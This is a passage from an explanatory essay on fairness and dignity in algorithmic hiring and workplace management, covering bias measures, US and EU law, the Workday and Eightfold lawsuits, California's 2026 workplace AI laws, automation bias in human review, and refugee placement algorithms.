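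Suppose that 50 people in group B could do the job well, the same number as in A, but biased reviews count 20 of them as unqualified. Suppose also that the tool has learned what those 20 have in common, such as a career break that managers dislike, and selects only four of them (20%). An audit based on the reviews would produce the figures in the table and show equal error rates. But the tool would select only 28 of the 50 capable people in B (56%), compared with 40 of the 50 in A (80%).

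The harm depends on how the mistakes arise. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) considers records that wrongly mark a random subset of qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified. In that case, a rule that selects the same share of people recorded as qualified from each group also selects the same share of those who are truly qualified. In the example, this would happen if the 20 people had nothing in common that the tool could detect. Mistakes caused by managers' prejudices are probably less random.

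Biased records also make fairness seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. *How to be fair?* (2024) shows that if the groups are truly alike in the way a fairness rule assumes, and only the labels are biased, a model that predicts the true outcomes accurately will also satisfy the rule. Such a model seems less accurate on old records only because their labels are biased. The assumption is partly testable, because the paper shows that some datasets are unlikely to have come from a fair world with biased labels.

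Sometimes the difference in qualifications is real, perhaps because fewer people in group B could afford training, and better records won't remove it. In Hu's model, described earlier, employers' own behaviour can keep such a difference going. Someone who thinks employers should help to end it has a reason to want more equal selection rates, while someone who thinks employers should only judge applicants as they are now may prefer equal error rates. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, which is about what employers owe people.

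### Changing the data, the training or the ranking

An employer or vendor can intervene at three points, the earliest of which is the training data. One standard method, reweighing, counts some past cases more than others so that the groups look equally qualified. In the example, 40% of the 200 applicants are qualified. Counting each qualified person as 1.33 people in B and 0.8 in A brings the qualified total to 40 in both groups. Each unqualified person counts as 0.86 people in B and 1.2 in A.

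Reweighing works with almost any learning method, but it doesn't guarantee equal results between groups when the model is used on new applicants. If the original difference between groups was real, reweighing also teaches the model something false. Deleting information about sex or ethnicity is simpler but often fails, as Amazon found when its résumé tool picked up on other words associated with women.

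The developer can instead change the training objective, for example by minimising

$$\text{average error} + \lambda\,|s_A - s_B|,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' selection rates. With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, the program accepts up to one extra mistake per 1,000 applicants to narrow the gap by one percentage point. The developer could use the gap in error rates instead, or turn the limit on the gap into a constraint. This approach lets the model look for the least costly way to reduce the gap, but the developer has to retrain it whenever the standard changes. An employer that buys a finished tool usually can't do this.

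An employer can change the final ranking without access to the model, by setting a lower cut-off for one group or reserving places for it on the shortlist. This can add unqualified applicants. If the employer equalised selection rates by adding 12 randomly chosen people from the 62 the tool had rejected in group B, only about one would be qualified, because only 6 of the 62 were. Choosing the 12 with the highest scores would probably add more qualified people.

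This method also treats two people with the same score differently because of their group. Since 1991, US law has banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US employers therefore largely cannot use the most direct way to equalise selection rates.

All these methods require the developer or employer to know which group people belong to, at least while building or checking the tool.

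### Equally accurate models with different effects

Sometimes a narrower gap costs nothing. The tool in the example selects 88 people, of whom 64 are qualified. A different model might do this:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Qualified among all selected | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 38 | 64 | 0.76 |
| Second model | 48 | 40 | 64 | 0.83 |

Both models make 40 mistakes about 200 people, so accuracy alone gives an employer no reason to prefer either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives are common, because unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, other models will match its accuracy while making different mistakes. The paper concludes that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a model with less disparate impact than the original, though finding the one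 with the least is hard. It therefore argues that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) argues that an employer harms applicants needlessly if an equally effective model would have had less disparate impact. But a developer who compares hundreds of models on the same records will tend to pick one that looks fair partly by luck, so they need to check its fairness on new applicants.

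A rejected applicant would find it much harder to run the search. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data, and explores methods that need less.

Having so many models that are equally good at judging applicants also raises a problem for individuals, because some people whom the first model selects would be rejected by the second. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines the issue under Canadian discrimination law, argues that this arbitrariness can be an unfair burden in itself if it falls more heavily on minority applicants. A developer could check how often the candidate models disagree about people in each group and send the disputed cases to a recruiter.

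### Disparate impact in US law

Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral excludes more people from one group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case about a company that required applicants to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

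Courts use a three-step test. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The law thus uses unequal selection rates to start an inquiry but doesn't require equal ones. An employer with the first model in the example could defend it by showing that it predicts performance well, but this defence would be weaker if the applicant could produce the second model. The 1978 guidelines go further and tell employers who have two substantially equally valid procedures to use the one with less adverse impact.

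Federal policy has since turned against this approach. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC no longer uses the guidance in its *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how to assess AI selection tools for adverse impact.

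On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In the office's view, unequal selection rates matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. The office presumes that selection procedures are job-related and considers only irrational or arbitrary ones unlawful. It also says applicants must prove that any alternative would work as well and cost no more.

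Under this position, employers should treat individuals without regard to race, whatever selection rates result, so it doesn't use any of the three group measures. This creates a difficulty for employers who want to search for less discriminatory models, because under the opinion even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who chose the second model for its better selection ratio might therefore face a claim from group A. But under the same opinion, refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can support an inference of discrimination against group B.

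Former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies have disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that Supreme Court decisions allow both parts of Title VII to operate together, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* points out that the opinion doesn't bind private employers.

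The EEOC is nonetheless acting on the new policy. It planned to publish its final withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove, at least for the EEOC, the four-fifths guideline and the standard method of proving that a test is valid. The statute would remain, so applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, but employers would have less guidance on defending against them.

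The EEOC is also reducing the data available to detect discrimination. In July 2026, it proposed to stop requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their workers (EEOC, 2026). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). These reports cover staff, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a tool's selection rates. But the agency also plans to drop the rule that makes employers keep the records needed to calculate those rates.

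Some states are moving the other way. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* lists California, Illinois, Minnesota, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the places with their own reporting rules. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Employers there remain answerable under whichever definition of fairness discrimination law already uses, since the rule doesn't set its own.

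### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of these laws is a suit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and getting none of them. HR Dive reports that some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that they were automatic.

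Workday replies that its customers make the decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the claim that Workday is an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if they had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. This matters for the choice of objective because a vendor that could never be liable would have less reason to test its models for disparate impact.

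On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that applicants living outside California can sue under the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Lin also kept a disability claim alleging that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. Such signs can act as proxies, so a tool can disadvantage disabled people without any record of who is disabled. Lin dismissed a new claim concerning Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

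The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

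Workday's filings show how hard it is for outsiders to measure fairness between groups. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Without applicants' ages, nobody can compare selection rates for older and younger people.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end that way, so a tool could lower older applicants' chances considerably without changing what a typical plaintiff remembers. Comparing success rates by age, with and without the features, would be much better evidence.

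The disparate-impact claims depend on unequal selection rates, which a defendant may be able to justify by showing that the selection criteria are job-related. The Justice Department's opinion expressly excludes the age law, so the age claim is less exposed to the change in federal policy than Title VII claims about race and sex.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools and to renew it every year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about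 the tool.

The law therefore requires employers to have selection rates measured across groups, but doesn't require the rates to be equal. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure could lead to a lawsuit. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it can't show whether the tool selects good workers. It also doesn't use the name-swapping tests that researchers have applied to language models.

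Averages can also hide large differences. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from B for one job, but 60 of 100 from A and 40 of 100 from B for another. Overall, the tool selects 80 of the 200 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1, even though B's ratio for the second job is 0.67. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research that found tools can pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants. The city's rules sometimes allow employers to pool their data with other employers' data, which increases this risk.

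Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

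Enforcement has done little to correct this. Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but the city department responsible has relied mainly on complaints, and applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

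### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, along with systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

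The Act doesn't choose between the three measures or set a threshold like the four-fifths rule. A provider could check error rates and leave a large gap in selection rates, or the reverse. This flexibility makes sense given the impossibility theorem, but it lets a provider choose the measure on which its product looks best. Requiring providers to publish all three measures and the target variable would make that harder.

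The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). EU equality law already forbids neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Like US disparate-impact law, it starts from unequal results and allows a justification, but it has no standard ratio. To use this law, a rejected applicant still needs some evidence of how the tool treats other people.

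## Setting limits that no gain can buy off

A tool can treat all groups equally and still treat everyone badly. A warehouse that filmed its workers' faces and fired anyone who looked bored could pass every test of group fairness, as long as its errors fell evenly across groups. Many people would object even if the cameras raised output, probably on the grounds that the practice offends workers' dignity. That objection is hard to express as a weight, because setting a weight means specifying how much extra output would make the practice acceptable.

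Immanuel Kant gave the classic explanation in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that everything has either a price, meaning that something equivalent could replace it, or a dignity, meaning that nothing could. Most late changes to a rota have a price, since many workers would move a shift for $20 and feel no worse off. People have dignity, in Kant's view, because they can act on reasons and set their own goals, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. This principle allows employers to use staff as a means of getting work done, but forbids using them in ways that ignore their ability to reason and choose, such as dismissing someone without letting them respond.

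A choice experiment like Mas and Pallais's could probably find the extra pay at which applicants would accept the face-reading cameras, and an economist might call that the price of their dignity. But people who badly need a job would accept them for the least money, so a program that used these prices would put the cameras wherever the poorest people work.

Robert Nozick put the idea in a form closer to programming. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) distinguishes goals, which people try to achieve as far as possible, from side constraints, which limit what they may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose an employer could catch a bullying supervisor by secretly analysing the emotions in all staff phone calls. If the employer's goal is to minimise humiliation at work, it should analyse the calls whenever doing so humiliates people less than the supervisor does. If the employer accepts a side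 constraint against reading people's emotions, it has to catch the supervisor some other way. Nozick left open whether such constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe, but few decisions about rotas or dismissals have stakes that high.

### What dignity could require at work

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics, because it adds nothing to respect for people and their autonomy. The word is too vague to put into a program. An employer can avoid much of this vagueness by listing specific things that workers may claim and setting a limit for each.

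| What workers may claim | A possible limit | How an employer could comply and still fail them |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from some kinds of watching | No inferring of emotions and no cameras in toilets | It tracks every movement by other means |
| Reasons | No punishment without a written reason specific to the person | It gives a true reason that wasn't the one that counted |
| A chance to contest a decision | No dismissal until someone has answered the worker's reply | It hears every reply and never changes its mind |
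| Some control over pace | A maximum target, and breaks that don't lower anyone's score | It ties pay so closely to speed that nobody takes the breaks |
| Judgement by a person in grave matters | A named manager, free to refuse, decides every dismissal | It appoints a manager who approves everything |

An inspector could use records to check most of the limits in the middle column. The failures in the last column are harder to detect because they depend on how people use the procedure.

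### A penalty and a limit

Let $Y(x)$ be the value of what a firm produces under plan $x$, and $D(x)$ the number of workers it dismisses without a person judging the case. A program with a penalty maximises

$$Y(x) - \lambda D(x),$$

while a program with a limit maximises

$$Y(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x) = 0.$$

A large enough gain outweighs the penalty but never the limit, as with the two workers who wanted particular jobs. With $\lambda$ at 1,000 dollars, the program with the penalty skips the human judgement to save 1,500 dollars. Raising $\lambda$ to a million dollars makes this rarer but does not rule it out.

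The standard objection is that every limit implies a price. An employer who turns down $1,500 to keep a hearing seems to value the hearing at more than $1,500, and might as well say so. Economists can calculate this implied price, called the shadow price. It is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser.

This objection is partly right, as an example about work pace shows. Suppose a warehouse worker who picks $p$ items an hour produces output worth $3p - 0.005p^2$ dollars, because mistakes increase with speed. A program with no limit would set the pace at 300 items, where output is worth $450 an hour. If the employer caps the pace at 240, output is worth $432. Raising the cap by one item would add about 60 cents an hour, so the cap's shadow price is $0.60. A penalty of $0.60 for each item of pace would also lead the program to choose 240, so here the penalty and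 the limit have the same effect.

They stop having the same effect when the stakes change, for instance if every item becomes worth twice as much in December.

| | Pace under the penalty | Pace under the limit | Shadow price of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 240 | 240 | $0.60 |
| Output worth twice as much | 270 | 240 | $1.20 |
| Output worth ten times as much | 294 | 240 | $6.00 |

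The shadow price of a limit on work pace measures what the firm gives up by keeping to the limit. That amount varies with the season, although back injuries and missed toilet breaks harm workers just as much all year. A program bound by the limit may calculate and report the shadow price, but may not raise the pace in response.

People with the authority to change the limit may still want to know how much it costs the firm. Somebody chose 240 items when they could have chosen 250, and if forgoing the extra ten costs the firm a lot of money and spares workers very little, managers and staff might agree to raise the cap. That would be a deliberate decision that people could argue about, unlike a faster pace that appears on everyone's scanner because orders went up.

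A limit also has to concern something the employer controls, such as "no dismissal before a person has heard the worker". Only a firm that never dismissed anyone could be sure of meeting a limit of "no wrongful dismissals", because any method of judging people sometimes goes wrong. Limits can also conflict, so that no plan meets them all. An employer needs to decide in advance who may suspend which limit in an emergency. Otherwise a manager will improvise, or a programmer will quietly turn a limit into a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh.

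### What monitoring and pace do to workers

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* gives more detail from the employer survey mentioned at the start, which covered over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Monitoring tools include software that tracks work speed, location, fatigue or the tone of conversations. In the four European countries, 67% of firms used such tools, compared with 32% in Japan. US firms commonly used tools of every type. Firms were more cautious about punishment than reward. Across all countries, 14% had tools to sanction poor performance and 23% had tools to reward good performance.

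Nearly two thirds of managers who used algorithmic management software had at least one concern about it. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27%). Managers can't explain a decision to a worker if they can't follow the logic behind it, and the worker can't contest it if nobody is responsible. However, 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) also report in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* that managers often thought the tools improved their own job satisfaction.

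The survey asked managers, so it is weak evidence about the people they manage. Worker surveys cited in the OECD's work are less favourable. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, lists lower job satisfaction and trust, heavier workloads and more stress. TUAC also notes that these effects can be milder in Nordic countries, where workers have more influence over company decisions. Some of the difference could come from other features of Nordic workplaces.

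Studies of electronic monitoring find small average effects. A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. These averages cover many kinds of monitoring, so some practices could still do serious harm and others could be useful. But the near-zero correlation with performance suggests that many limits on monitoring would reduce employers' output very little, in which case their shadow price is close to zero.

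Warehouses provide the most worrying evidence on work pace. Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 US states for *Pain Points*. Forty-one per cent said they had been injured at work, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The survey had no comparison group and can't separate the effects of software from those of heavy lifting.

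A 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee comes closer to isolating the effect of pace. It describes Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study of a period in the pandemic when the company had stopped disciplining workers for being too slow. The study linked speed to injuries and recommended keeping the change, but according to the committee, Amazon's leaders refused because they worried about productivity. Amazon says a later internal review found the study's analysis faulty. If the committee is right, the company knew about the injuries and weighed them against output, so a more complete objective might not have helped, but a limit on pace would have. A 2021 California law sets a modest limit by forbidding warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet.

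### Whether people find it demeaning

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found that workers can prefer an algorithm to a boss. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes the study, in which Bai, Dai and colleagues followed 50 warehouse pickers for two weeks in 2019. An algorithm chose all the pickers' lists of items, which were equally difficult. Half the pickers received each list from a manager who seemed to have a say in it, while the others scanned a barcode and believed that an algorithm had chosen the list.

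Workers who thought an algorithm was responsible were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after adjusting for differences such as the time of day. They also considered the process fairer. The gains were largest among people who cared most about fairness at work. A second field experiment had similar results.

Fifty people is a small sample, though the data covered nearly 4,500 lists. Part of the gain may also come from avoiding the encounter with a manager. More importantly, the experiment changed only who seemed to assign the work. It didn't set anyone a faster target or monitor one group more closely, so it can't show that workers would welcome either. It does count against the broad claim that taking orders from software is demeaning in itself. A picker may reasonably prefer a program to a supervisor who might have favourites.

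Other experiments suggest that the reaction depends on what the algorithm decides. In a 2018 online experiment, Min Kyung Lee, who led the food-donation project described earlier, asked people to imagine various decisions about workers. Participants considered algorithms and human managers equally fair at assigning tasks and scheduling work. They considered algorithms less fair than managers at hiring and evaluating people, and some found being judged by a machine dehumanising.

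Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) offer an explanation in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*. In four laboratory experiments and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in a real organisation, participants thought an algorithm had considered less of the relevant information than a human making the same personnel decision. They felt it had reduced them to numbers and ignored context. This belief isn't always correct, since the recruiters in earlier studies read résumés carelessly. But the complaint is about more than accuracy, because an evaluation that leaves out the reasons a person would give for their conduct also fails to treat them as someone who has reasons.

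The Alibaba result fits this pattern, because dividing up similar lists of items doesn't require anyone to judge a picker's character or effort. An employer could let software assign the work and still require a person to decide whether a worker has done it badly enough to lose their job.

### Bans on reading emotions

California turned part of this thinking into law on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on AI at work. A California Assembly analysis describes the practices that worried legislators, such as using webcams to judge workers' attention from their facial expressions and tracking their body temperature, sweat and bathroom visits.

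California's AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance to recognise or predict workers' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). It has no exception for tools that raise productivity, so it is a limit in the formal sense. It sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has banned emotion inference at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Another California bill, AB 1331, generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

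The final version of AB 1883 is narrower than the one the Assembly analysed, which also covered inferences from how people walk and inferences about whether they were engaging in legally protected activity. An employer may still record every pause between items. The law also allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and the wording leaves some doubt about whether this exception includes tools that infer emotions. The earlier version explicitly excluded them. A haulage company might argue that a camera used to look for distress in drivers' faces is a safety tool.

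The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, although courts can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop. An employer who considers only the fine could treat it as the price of breaking the ban. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for it, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. Whether a legal limit works as a limit therefore depends on courts being willing to stop the practice.

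### Seeing and disputing a score

Workers and applicants can't contest a score they don't know about. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action filed in January 2026, two jobseekers allege that Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, rates applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" without letting them see or correct the information behind the rating. They say the information includes social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and that employers often reject applicants with low scores before anyone reads their applications.

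The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells credit reports, and must therefore follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires such agencies to let people inspect and correct reports that affect their chances of a job. They don't claim that the scores are biased. The complaint quotes a warning in the Congressional Record of 1970 that computers could reduce a person's life to "impersonal 'blips'" and make that person unemployable without their knowledge. The same passage calls a person's good name "beyond price", which is close to Kant's definition of dignity.

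Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers provided, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). In the brief summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it sells software, not reports, and doesn't compile dossiers from third parties. These claims matter because the court has to decide whether Eightfold is a reporting agency and whether its scores are consumer reports. A federal regulator said in 2024 that the Act covers algorithmic scores for employment, but the Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by the start of September.

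A win for the plaintiffs would help an applicant whose profile lists the wrong degree. It would do less for someone whose profile is accurate but whom the model underrates, because correcting a record doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the conclusions drawn from it.

### California's rule on dismissal

The other main law from September is SB 947. From 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision, and must drop the system's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the worker a written notice with the name of a human contact or other contact details, and the worker can ask for a description of their own data that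 the system used.

Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 as too broad, and the legislature weakened this one before it passed. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) promised "independent verification" of the system's output and a ban on using personal information to predict what workers will do. One version, described in an analysis by the California Legislature, required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", but the final law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. The March version gave workers access to their data (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, *SB 947*, 2026), but the final law gives them only a description of it.

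A dispute at Meta shows why the source of the reviewer's evidence matters. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that employees allege AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave and that the company used the scores to choose whom to lay off. A judge declined to stop the layoffs but said the claims raised serious questions. Suppose a system gives someone a low score because they produced nothing in March, when they were on leave. A reviewer who checks the score against the output data will only confirm that the person produced nothing. The reviewer would discover the mistake by looking at the leave records or asking the worker.

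The law's duties also depend on how much the employer relied on the system. A company that calls the score one factor among many may conclude that it owes the worker neither corroboration nor a notice. If the worker shows in court that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps, but a worker who received no notice may never learn that the employer used one. A union can also agree to waive the law if the contract says so clearly and contains its own protection from algorithmic management.

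The civil penalty is $500 per violation, as it is under AB 1883. If a proper review takes $100 of a manager's time, the penalty alone makes reviewing cheaper than skipping the review only if the employer has more than a one-in-five chance of paying it. Lawsuits for damages increase the expected cost of a violation, but mostly for employers whose workers find out about the violation.

### Reviewers who approve everything

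Even an honest reviewer may do little to correct an AI's recommendations, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions despite evidence against them, which psychologists call automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even participants who considered them low-quality.

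Poland's employment service tried human review on a national scale. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks had the final say, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had little time for each case, and some feared trouble with their superiors if they overrode the program. These pressures may explain the low rate, though an accurate program would also rarely need correcting. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

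Review can work better when the reviewer has information the program lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than the correct scores, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the details of each report and could look up the family's records, so they had their own grounds for doubt. This finding supports the independent investigation that California's legislature removed.

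*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Explaining the AI's suggestion helped less. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, so managers with many cases will probably avoid them unless someone insists.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. Human review can also make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift blame away from the people who chose it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

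An employer could run such a test cheaply by slipping 50 invented cases with known mistakes, such as a low score caused by sick leave, into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers caught only five, the employer would have good reason to think they would also miss most real wrongful dismissals of this kind. SB 947 doesn't require such a test, so an employer can comply without knowing whether its reviewers ever catch a mistake.

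## Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

Governments that spread newly arrived refugees across a country often give them little say in where they live. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) describes how case officers traditionally made these decisions using local quotas and their own judgement. In the past few years, some agencies have started using an algorithm to recommend a place for each family, so that more refugees find work. Researchers have since estimated how much including other aims would reduce employment, and have disagreed about whether the predicted employment gains are real.

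### How the programs work

The two best-known programs are GeoMatch, from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford and ETH Zurich, and Annie Moore, which the US resettlement agency HIAS has used. Both predict how likely each refugee is to find work in each place, then search for the assignment with the highest expected number of refugees in work.

GeoMatch learns from the records of refugees whom officers placed in earlier years. It fits a separate model for each place, using facts such as age, sex, education, language skills and country of origin. If there are 40 places, each new arrival gets 40 predictions. Let $p_{ij}$ be the predicted chance that refugee $i$ will find work in place $j$, and let $z_{ij}$ equal 1 if the program sends them there and 0 if not. The program maximises

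$$\sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} z_{ij}$$

under the constraints that everyone goes to exactly one place and that no place receives more people than it has room for. This is the same problem as matching two workers to two jobs, but with far more people and places.

Families arrive throughout the year, and many countries have to place each one before they know who will come next. Sending every family to its best available place would fill the most promising towns early, perhaps with people who would have done nearly as well elsewhere. Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, describe a version of GeoMatch designed to avoid this. It simulates the rest of the year's arrivals many times, finds the best assignment for everyone in each simulation, and sends the current family to the place that family was assigned most often. In a test on US arrivals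 from 2016, this achieved 95% of the predicted employment that would have been possible with perfect foresight. Always choosing the best available place achieved 81%, the placement officers' actual decisions achieved 69%, and random placement achieved 67%.

In the United States, the resettlement agency Global Refuge has used GeoMatch to choose among its local affiliates. *Unintended Impacts of Automation for Integration?* (Kappenberger, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues) reports that Switzerland has used it to distribute refugees among its 26 cantons. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GeoMatch project that the Dutch reception agency COA started in 2021, which covers 35 labour-market regions and entered a trial phase in 2025. Case workers officially make the final decision. Refugees with family ties usually go where their relatives live, so GeoMatch mostly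 places people without such ties.

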